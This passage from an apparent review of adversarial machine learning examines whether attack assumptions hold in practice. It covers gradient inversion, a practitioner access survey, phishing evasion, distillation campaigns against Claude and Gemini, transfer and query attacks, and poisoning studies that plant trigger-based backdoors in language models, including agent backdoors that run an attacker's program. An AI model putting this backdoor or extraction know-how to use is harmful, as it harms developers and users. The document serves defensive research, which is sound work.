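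The batch statistics improved the best reconstruction more than the average one. In batches of 32, the best reconstruction had a distance of 0.18 with the statistics and 0.29 without them. The test of repeated labels used only one batch for each condition, and the attacker knew the labels throughout. It therefore shows that images of the same class are hard to separate, but it doesn't show what happens when the labels are secret.

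No study has removed every assumption from the same attack, but the choice of network probably matters most. Guo and colleagues found that the attack did worse on one image with a 50-layer network than on 64 images with an 18-layer network of the same family. Trained networks were also harder to attack than untrained ones. Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern networks using full-size ImageNet photographs, with one image per batch and known labels. Only the attack on Swin-T produced a partly recognizable picture.

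Of the assumptions that don't involve the network, having one image per batch seems the most important. When Valadi and colleagues added a second image to the Swin-T batch, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise.

They also measured how much of a reconstruction comes from what the attacker already has by starting the attack from the private image with varying amounts of noise added. This is far more help than a real attacker would get. The tests used small images and networks adapted to them. The attack on Swin-T recovered the image from any starting point, so the gradient supplied the information. For three other networks, the result was only as good as the starting image.

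These negative results have limits. Valadi and colleagues tested one image per setting and excluded attacks with learned generators or similar aids. They cite an earlier attack, GradViT, that used a second, pretrained network to recover full-size images from a modern type of network. They also warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low-resolution images, much like the set-ups they found vulnerable.

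A different kind of attack calculates the image directly instead of adjusting a guess, and it may not need small batches. In a fully connected layer, where each unit receives every pixel, a unit's gradient for one pixel's weight is the pixel's value times an error signal. The gradient for the unit's bias, a constant it adds to its input, is the error signal alone. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives the pixel's value. For example, if the pixel is 0.5 and the error signal is 0.2, the gradients are 0.1 and 0.2, and 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.

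With two images, the gradients are added together. If the first image has a pixel of 0.5 and an error signal of 0.2, and the second has a pixel of 1.0 and an error signal of 0.3, the division gives (0.1 + 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.8, a blend of the two pixels. Earlier attacks avoided blends by having a malicious server alter the model so that each unit responded to only one image, but hospitals could detect the alteration.

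*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) separates the images with a method from error-correcting codes, in which each recovered piece helps to separate the rest. The attacker recovered 94% to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 from a single update, without altering the model. The collapse with two images therefore shows a weakness of attacks that adjust a guess, and a hospital should not rely on large batches alone to protect its patients' X-rays.

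## What access do attackers have in practice?

The experiments so far removed an assumption and measured how well the attack still worked. Another way to test an assumption is to count how many deployed systems meet it. Membership inference against the hospital's classifier works only if an outsider can submit an X-ray and see the classifier's output. If few deployed models allow this, even a very accurate attack has few targets.

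### A survey of 271 practitioners

Grosse and colleagues surveyed people who build AI systems about what outsiders could access. They recruited participants from April 21 to July 6, 2023, through personal contacts, social media and Slack groups for machine learning practitioners, and did not pay them. Participants had to work directly with models or their data, which excluded people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. The 43 questions covered outsiders' access to the training data, parameters, inputs and outputs, the number of queries outsiders could make, and how much of the data came from public sources. Participants with several projects chose one to describe and may have picked a favorite.

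Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question and 70 answered only some. The researchers kept the partial responses and calculated percentages from all 271 participants, so missing answers lower the percentages for the answers given.

| What outsiders could reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Queries, but not outputs | 7.4% |
| Queries, outputs and training data | 2.6% |
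| Queries, outputs and parameters | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Other combinations | about 3% |
| Unknown (at least one of the four answers missing) | 25.1% |

If the people who skipped a question resembled the rest, the first figure would be about 44% and the second about 33%.

The researchers counted 37.3% of participants as meeting the basic access conditions for membership inference, because outsiders could both query their systems and see the outputs. This includes the 4.4% whose training data was also open to outsiders, so an attacker could look up a record instead of inferring whether it was there. The count does not cover the attack's other requirements. The survey did not ask about shadow data, and the researchers dropped a planned question about confidence scores because it did not suit every kind of AI system.

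The figure may also be too low, because the survey treated a company's clients as insiders. If the hospital let only registered doctors use its classifier, it could have answered "under access control" and not been counted in the 37.3%, even though any of those doctors could run the attack.

White-box access was much rarer. Only 7.7% of participants made their model's parameters available to outsiders, and 4.1% met the conditions for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

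### How many queries can an outsider make?

The survey asked how many outputs a third party could query over the model's lifetime. Of the participants, 36.5% said none, and another 19.1% did not answer. Most of the rest reported either a limit below 100 or no limit. When asked about access in general, 48.1% said that outsiders could not query the model, and the paper doesn't explain why this figure is higher than 36.5%.

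The paper's table lists these two groups at 15.5% and 15.6%, but its text reverses the two figures. Of 271 participants, 42 would be 15.5% and 43 would be 15.9%, so each group probably had 42 people.

Grosse and colleagues compared the limits with the number of queries that published attacks needed, using existing reviews of 11 black-box evasion papers and 40 on model extraction. The last column below gives the total number of participants whose limit might be high enough for the attack.

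| Queries needed | Evasion papers | Extraction papers | Models that might allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2 | 5 | 44% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 29% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 24% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 17% |

Few participants set a query limit between 100 and 100,000, the range where most of the papers fall, and the researchers conclude that the literature often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice. But an attack that needs 500 queries can also be used against a model with no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than it looks. An attack that needed fewer than 100 queries would have about 50% more targets.

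For membership inference, query limits matter mostly to attackers without shadow data. An outsider who already has similar X-rays needs as little as one query per patient, so they could check dozens of people under a limit of 99. The search that Shokri and colleagues used to make shadow data took about 4.7 million queries. An attacker could run that search on the 42 models with no limit, and perhaps on three others with limits above 100,000.

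### How much training data can an outsider alter?

Outsiders could access the training data in 6.6% of participants' projects and could not in 71.6%. But an attacker can also poison data before the developer collects it. About 42% of the participants whose training data was closed to outsiders had taken at least 1% of it from public sources, such as the internet.

The researchers used the public share of participants' data as a stand-in for the share an attacker could alter, and compared it with the shares altered in published attacks. In a review of 16 poisoning papers, the attacks in 13 altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. Of 32 papers on backdoors, a form of poisoning that plants a hidden trigger in the model, 20 used attacks that altered 10% to 30%, and the rest used attacks that altered less. Fewer than 10.7% of participants had a public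 share between 10% and 30%. The public share was zero for 30.3% of participants and above zero but below 10% for another 20.4%.

The answer options may exaggerate how rare the middle range is, because they jumped from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%" and left no option for a participant with 20% public data. But using the share of public data as a stand-in for attacker access overstates that access, since it assumes the attacker controls every public source a developer uses. Someone who can edit a few web pages controls far less, so papers that alter 10% or more of the data probably do assume too much.

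Attackers may be able to plant a backdoor in a developer's model without access to the developer's data, by poisoning a model that the developer then fine-tunes. Almost half of participants (48.1%) fine-tuned someone else's model.

### How far the survey can be trusted

Practitioners reported only the access they knew about, so their answers miss leaks, stolen credentials and misconfigured servers. About 77% of participants worked for organizations headquartered in North America or Europe. The reported margin of error of about 6% applies to a random sample, but the participants were volunteers. Only 51.7% had models in production, so some answers describe systems that no outsider could have reached yet.

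The survey's date matters more, because in mid-2023 companies had only begun to build language models into their products. The survey also left out people who merely used such services. Attackers' access may be very different for a chatbot that answers anyone with an account. A later paper, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), reports a survey of only 12 professionals, mainly about their training and concerns. Some of them were recruited at a 2023 conference, so their answers may be no newer. The 2023 percentages are therefore a dated estimate for conventional models and a poor guide to language-model services.

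### What phishers do to get past a detector

Even where outsiders have enough access for a published attack, they may prefer a simpler method. In many evasion papers, the attacker uses gradients, which measure how each pixel of an image affects the model's output, to change all the pixels slightly in the direction that produces the wrong answer. This requires the model's parameters, a surrogate model, or many queries to estimate the gradients.

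Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for attempts to fool machine learning in the records of a security company. The company's detector uses image classifiers to spot phishing pages, which imitate a known brand's website to steal passwords. The researchers limited their search to the 40 sites that phishers imitated most often. In July 2022 the detector analyzed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because its classifications of them were uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. The others were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

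The phishers used simple tricks on the 100 pages, often more than one at a time. They changed the lettering of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left the name out on 16. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none of them requires knowledge of the model.

Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out that attackers used gradients, since a page made with them might look like the result of a good guess. The way they chose the pages is also a weakness. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that a detector of this kind blocks pages with a high phishing score, treats those with a low score as harmless and sends the middle group to analysts. A fully successful gradient attack would lower a page's score enough to put it in the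 harmless group, where nobody would have looked. The case shows that simple tricks are common among the pages that confuse the detector, but it is weaker evidence about the pages that fool it completely.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites the same case as a sign that real attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, with more than 9,000 pages evading the detector. That number counts every uncertain page, including the many that showed no sign of an attempt to fool the detector. Both papers observe that phishers rely on their knowledge of the trade. They differ mainly over whether a blurred logo counts as an adversarial attack.

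A phisher also has to fool a person. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most participants spotted the clumsy pages, but some well-made ones deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts. A gradient attack that got past the detector would still fail if it left the page looking odd.

### Why attackers might not bother with gradients

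Deployed models usually sit inside larger systems, which makes black-box access harder to use. At Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, a spammer's post goes through three other layers of defence, which look for automated activity, illegitimate accounts and unusual behaviour, before it reaches the classifier that judges its content. A script that sends thousands of test images would probably fail at the first layer. Blocked spammers usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only 20% included experiments on a real system.

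The other reason is the effort required. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that computing an adversarial input is easy compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without a recognizable pattern. He also asked why a defender should prioritize this threat when so many ordinary attacks already get through.

A 2021 contest shows that the number of queries can be a misleading measure of the effort an attack takes. Contestants altered ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, and four teams succeeded every time. The winning team of two used only 320 queries but took 42 days, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did. Another team, made up of one person, used 608 queries but finished in 12 days. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages instead of copying the detectors.

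*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects network intrusions, also says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. But it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it does not independently confirm their finding. It adds that outsiders cannot normally query such systems.

### Could attacks be going unrecorded?

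Public records contain few attacks of the kind that researchers study. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, which then held more than 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. By March 2026, the database had grown to 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It also covers harm not caused by attacks, such as a fatal crash involving an autonomous car and a wrongful arrest after a facial-recognition error.

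The count also depends heavily on the search. A journalist writing about spammers who beat a filter would be unlikely to use the phrase "adversarial machine learning", so a search for that phrase could miss the story. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) used broader keywords such as "attack" and got 254 results for 2018 to 2024, but found only 26 documented scenarios in MITRE ATLAS, a specialist catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

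The database may undercount these attacks because victims don't notice or report them. If one attack in a hundred reaches the database, the eight records represent 800 attacks, but nobody knows the real proportion. The database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains, so an attack that nobody noticed cannot appear in it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that recorded AI incidents of all kinds rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, and calls such figures severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and the law requires them to report only serious cases. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sees a similar bias in the research literature, where academics publish attacks while companies keep their defences private.

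Asking practitioners gives a mixed answer. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks on machine learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realize. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a separate survey of 139 practitioners, found cases of evasion and poisoning, including some that had never reached the media, but concluded that they were less common than ordinary security incidents. The 2023 survey asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers centered on 50 out of 100 and spread widely on both sides, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to use.

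A much larger set of records has the same limitation. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared security practitioners' ranking of language-model risks with a ranking based on 6,639 labeled incidents, most of them from databases of software flaws. The two rankings agreed only weakly. For three risks, including data and model poisoning, Lambros and Wilson could not estimate what share of real incidents their method would find, so the final ranking used the practitioners' votes alone. A low count of poisoning incidents in these records is therefore not evidence that poisoning is rare.

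A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that they are rare when such attacks would leave traces. Phishing pages have to be visible to their victims, and analysts inspect thousands of them, so the shortage of sophisticated examples is some evidence that attackers rarely use them. A search that sends millions of queries to the hospital's classifier should also stand out in its logs. But an outsider who uploads one patient's X-ray and reads the confidence score looks like any doctor using the website, so the hospital would have nothing to report.

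## Do the assumptions behind copying, fooling and poisoning a model hold up?

Testing an assumption can raise an estimate of risk as well as lower it. Millions of queries to the hospital's classifier would stand out in its logs, which should make the model hard to copy, but attackers have sent tens of millions of requests to commercial language models. A simple poisoning attack on a large language model turned out to need 250 documents instead of more than 100,000.

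### Training a copy on the target's answers

In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to the target and trains a surrogate model on the answers. The inputs need no correct labels, because the target's answers take their place. If the target returns probabilities, the attacker adjusts the surrogate to minimize:

loss = −Σ p × log q

Here *p* is the target's probability for a class, *q* is the surrogate's, and the sum covers all the classes. Suppose the hospital's model gives an X-ray a 78% chance of showing pneumonia. A surrogate that outputs 50% has a loss of 0.69. The loss is lowest, at 0.53, when the surrogate also outputs 78%. If the hospital showed only the word "pneumonia", the attacker would have to train the surrogate toward 100%, without knowing that the target's probability was only 78%.

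Researchers judge a copy partly by its fidelity, the share of new inputs on which it gives the same answer as the target. Fidelity differs from accuracy. If the copy and the target each get 90% of X-rays right but make their mistakes on different patients, they agree on only 80%. A copy needs accuracy to be a working product and fidelity to be useful for finding the target's weak spots.

Fidelity also needs a baseline. If the hospital's model answers "no pneumonia" for 85% of the test images, a surrogate that always gives that answer has a fidelity of 85%, even though it hasn't learned to tell the images apart.

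### Where do the questions come from?

An attacker who wants to copy the hospital's classifier has to send it images. Other X-rays would be best, but unrelated pictures are easier to get, and the classifier will label even a picture of a dog. But if it labels nearly every dog "no pneumonia", a surrogate trained on those labels learns little about how the classifier distinguishes sick lungs from healthy ones.

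The attacker could also generate inputs and use the target's answers to improve them, as Shokri and colleagues did to create artificial shopping records. The attacker then needs queries instead of data.

Suitable inputs don't guarantee a good copy either. Liu and colleagues used images from the same collections as the training data, and their copy of a badly overfitted model was still poor.

To measure how much the source of the inputs matters, a tester would change only the source and keep the target, the surrogate's design and the number of queries the same. The tester should then measure fidelity on real X-rays that the attacker never sent. Repeating the test with more queries would show whether unrelated or generated images eventually match real X-rays, and how many queries that takes.

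Companies that copy language models seem to have little trouble finding inputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by Chinese AI companies against its Claude models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi fed Claude their customers' conversations with their own models, so the questions came from the kind of use they wanted to serve. Xiaomi also had Claude write both sides of some conversations. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, so it did not need to query Claude for those.

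### How many answers can a copier get?

Extraction attacks that need more than 100,000 queries looked impractical in 2023, when few of the practitioners that Grosse and colleagues surveyed allowed that many.

Training one model on another's answers is also a standard technique, which developers call distillation and often use to make smaller versions of their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three companies of doing this to Claude without permission, in over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. The September report gave much larger numbers:

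| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

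Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that the accusation covered 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one covered by the September count.

Per-account query limits do little against an attacker with thousands of accounts. Over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 requests per account. If it spread them evenly, even a lifetime limit of 99 queries per account would not have stopped it. Alibaba used each account more heavily. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly one request per account every 100 seconds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of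 unrelated customers.

Other companies have reported the same kind of attack on a smaller scale. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to extract the reasoning of Google's Gemini model. The company recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. Google considers copying a risk to developers but typically not to ordinary users.

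In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation. They named six companies and said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 didn't come out until that August. The list may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

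### What the disclosures show about copying

The counts are good evidence that a determined company can get a very large query budget, but weaker evidence about the quality of the copies, because none of the disclosures includes a fidelity figure. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

Some exchanges were used for purposes other than training a copy. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed off Claude's answers to their customers as their own models' work, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already extracted. An exchange with a language model is also not equivalent to one query in an image-classifier paper, because a single answer can contain thousands of tokens to learn from. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the evidence for who was behind each campaign,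 such as request metadata, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute.

A model's owner can limit how much each answer reveals. For example, Claude shows users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. One company tried to get around such protections with more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most of the techniques failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Blocking nearly every attempt is not enough if an attacker can make thousands of them and needs only one to work.

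Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, after stronger safeguards weakened its attacks. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model because they considered those less well protected.

The hospital could check each doctor's identity before opening an account, whereas a service that sells access to anyone with a payment card has trouble telling a new customer from a banned one. A company that hopes to save much of the cost of developing a leading language model also has reason to put in more effort than someone who wants an X-ray classifier.

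### Fooling a model through a surrogate

A surrogate can also help an attacker fool the original model. In evasion, the attacker looks for a small change δ to an input *x* that makes the model misclassify *x* + δ. Most research on images limits the change in each pixel to a fixed amount ε, so that people don't notice the change. The attacker may want a particular wrong answer or accept any wrong answer.

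In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the change to the input on a surrogate model, whose parameters they can see, and then tries it on the target. An invented example with three-pixel images shows why this can work. The target multiplies the pixels by 3, −2 and 1 and adds the results to get a score. The surrogate has learned 2, −1 and −1 instead. The attacker wants to lower the target's score.

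| Attacker uses | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Effect on the target's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own numbers | −ε | +ε | −ε | −6ε |
| The surrogate's numbers | −ε | +ε | +ε | −4ε |

The surrogate gets the direction wrong for only one pixel, despite having the wrong value for every pixel, so the attack keeps two-thirds of its strength. But if the score had to fall by 5ε to change the answer, the transfer attack would fail where a white-box attack would succeed.

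Transfer therefore depends on how closely the surrogate imitates the target. Duddu, He and colleagues, in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, list four factors that help: attacker data that overlaps with the training data, data from a similar distribution, a surrogate that behaves like the target, and a similar architecture. The same factors also help the shadow models used for membership inference.

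### Searching for a weak spot with queries

An attacker without a good surrogate can experiment on the target itself. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate how much each pixel matters:

effect of a pixel ≈ (score with the pixel raised by *h* − original score) / *h*

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so measuring the effect of each one separately takes 3,073 queries for a single step, and an attack takes many steps. Some practical attacks estimate these effects with fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions. Others skip the estimate and keep any random change that helps. Rounding the scores can hinder both methods, because a website that shows whole percentages would display both 78.01% and 78.03% as 78%.

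If the target returns only a label, most small changes to an image leave that label the same. So the attacker usually starts from an image that already gets the desired wrong answer, then moves it toward the original while checking that the answer stays wrong.

In a hybrid attack, the attacker finds a promising change on a surrogate and refines it by querying the target, or uses the target's answers to improve the surrogate.

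### How the assumptions change which attack looks best

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) sorts 164 attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, how much detail the target's answers contain, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's auxiliary data. It treats access to ready-made models separately, since an attacker can download a model without having any data.

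The assumption about queries holds in some settings and not in others. A malware author may have no way to test a file against the victim's scanner, but someone who owns a device with an encrypted model inside can query it as often as they like without anyone noticing.

The survey found that researchers had concentrated on a few combinations and neglected others that matter in practice. One neglected case is a service that returns confidence scores for only its top few classes. Suya and colleagues beat the best published result for this case by adapting attacks designed for full lists of scores, but their attack still did worse than attacks that use only the label.

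This means that the published attacks for this case understated the risk. Extra information can't protect the target, because an attacker can always ignore the scores and run the label-only attack. A tester should run every attack that the available information allows, including those designed for attackers who know less.

The survey also found papers that gave their own attack more knowledge than the older attacks they compared it with. In one case, when Suya and colleagues gave the older attack surrogate models too, the new attack no longer beat it.

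Which attack performs best also depends on how the attacks are compared. Methods that estimate gradients do better when the goal is the smallest possible change, while random search tends to do better when the size of the change is fixed in advance. Studies of transfer attacks often give every method the same number of steps, although steps take longer in some methods than in others. When Suya and colleagues gave each method equal time instead, some attacks could run for more steps and succeeded more often.

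### Counting suspicious queries instead of all queries

A count of queries treats them all as equally costly, but an attacker who is trying to get a banned image past a filter loses little from a query that the filter accepts. A query that it blocks may cost them the account. Suppose the service closes an account after ten blocked images:

| Attack | Total queries | Blocked queries | Accounts used up |
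|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 40 |
| B | 3,000 | 100 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how counting total queries could rank the wrong attack first. Attack A looks three times as efficient by that measure, yet uses up four times as many accounts. Attack B would be the greater threat to a service that checks identities, though the difference might not matter to an attacker with access to a reseller's 20,000 accounts.

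Attackers could also share the cost. Someone searching for an input that fools the target usually throws away the failed attempts, along with the target's answer to each. Duddu and colleagues point out that these pairs of inputs and answers are useful to anyone training a surrogate, so one attacker could sell them to another. The trade in Claude transcripts shows that a market for a model's answers already exists, although those transcripts came from ordinary users, not failed attacks.

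### Poisoning: a share of the data or a number of documents?

Research on backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger, has mostly assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 5% or lower as typical, because an outsider can influence only a small part of what a developer collects.

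For a large language model, even a small share of the training data is a lot of text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens. If attackers needed to control a fixed share, poisoning would get harder as models and their training sets grew.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much less predictable the model's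 text became when they added the trigger.

With 100 documents the backdoor did not work. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table compares this with the number of documents that an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
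|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | about 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | about 155,000 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, assuming a 0.1% share would have overstated the attacker's work by a factor of about 600.

The same pattern appeared in tests that took less compute. Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

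One likely reason is that the clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to make the model unlearn the response. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for the dilution. But clean training did slowly weaken the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

### The number depends on the behavior

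Later work supports counting poisoned documents but does not support 250 as a general threshold. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used input length as a trigger and succeeded 91% of the time on average with 90 poisoned samples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make a hidden extra tool call when the date reached a certain year. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half of the data. The attacker in that study publishes the model and controls all of its training, so the result shows how models learn such behavior, not what an outsider could achieve.

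Some models resist a backdoor for no obvious reason. In tests for *ToxScreen* (2026), a backdoor meant to change the sentiment of a model's answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed completely in those with 7 and 70 billion. Llama-3.1-8B resisted a backdoor meant to make it misclassify text, yet it was the model most vulnerable to one meant to stop it refusing harmful requests. A tester who tried one behavior on one model could easily reach the wrong conclusion about other behaviors or models.

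When a model sees poisoned text may matter as well. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poisoned text changes during training and depends on the model's size. But it measured how much the poison hurt performance on clean text, not how often a trigger worked.

### Does a backdoor survive later training?

Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, could remove a backdoor planted in pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test this in their pretraining experiments.

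In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program.

They compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which would turn up on that company's computers anyway. The table shows how often the finished agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts:

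| Parameters | Rare string | Ordinary file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

The file path is the more realistic assumption because it needs no further access after training. It also gave the stronger attack. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

But these results required about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts for the rare string in the largest model. The attack succeeded on 0.8% of about 1,000 test prompts with 50,000 documents and on 1.4% with 2,500, or roughly 8 and 14 successes. Each figure comes from a single training run, and chance clearly affects the results, since the comparison run with the full amount of poison reached 20.0%, about twice the three-run average. They did not report results for the file-path trigger at these smaller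 amounts.

The experiment also used a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together. It therefore can't show whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough for this more complicated behavior. It does show that a backdoor can survive clean training, but the evidence that a few hundred documents are enough comes from much simpler backdoors.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping less of the poisoning's effect. They used poisoned public discussions to make models prefer one name over another, without a trigger. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

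The two studies may disagree because of the trigger. Instruction training constantly involves a model's general preferences and can overwrite them, but it rarely affects a response that appears only after an unusual cue. The models also differ in size and training, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that varies only the trigger.

### Can an attacker get the documents into the training data?

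Anyone can publish 250 web pages, but a developer may not collect them or may filter them out. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models, and far more than 250 documents. The estimate is an upper limit for one well-known source. The poisoning experiments placed their documents directly in the training data, so they did not test whether an attacker could get them there.

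Filters that keep only high-quality text may offer less protection against poisoning than they seem to. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned samples with 1,900 clean ones for fine-tuning. The filter quickly removed openly harmful samples, but when the poison was optimized to survive, more than 90 of the 100 samples remained after the filter had discarded 90% of the data. That would raise the poisoned share from 5% to more than 45%. The attacker had prepared for this kind of filter, and a developer who also checks where each text came from might remove more.

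### Poisoning that makes other attacks easier

An attacker can also use poison to create the overfitting that membership inference exploits. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) added 1,000 airplane images, mislabeled as other things, to 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. To fit both these and the correctly labeled airplanes, the model had to learn details of individual pictures, and the AUC of a membership attack on airplanes rose from 0.69 to 0.93.

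So a low risk measured on a clean model may not hold if outsiders can add to the training data. But the attacker needs a shadow dataset from the same distribution to make the poison, and a person checking labels would notice an airplane labeled as a frog. A version of the attack with correct labels avoids the labeling problem but requires the attacker to know which pretrained network the owner started from.

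It also needs poison equal to 10% of the clean data, which is probably more than most outsiders could add, judging by the 2023 survey. Repeating the experiment with the same 1,000 images and increasingly large clean datasets would show whether this attack needs a fixed share of the data or, like the simple backdoors, only a fixed number of poisoned images.

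## Why do privacy audits assume a stronger attacker than real ones?

In a privacy audit, a tester attacks a model or training procedure to measure how much it leaks. Audits often give the attacker powers that few real ones have, such as a hand-picked record or a copy of nearly all the training data, because a test against a realistic outsider measures the risk only under today's conditions, which can change. In the poisoning experiments, for example, the records used to train a model became easier to identify when outsiders could add training data.

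### The argument for assuming the worst

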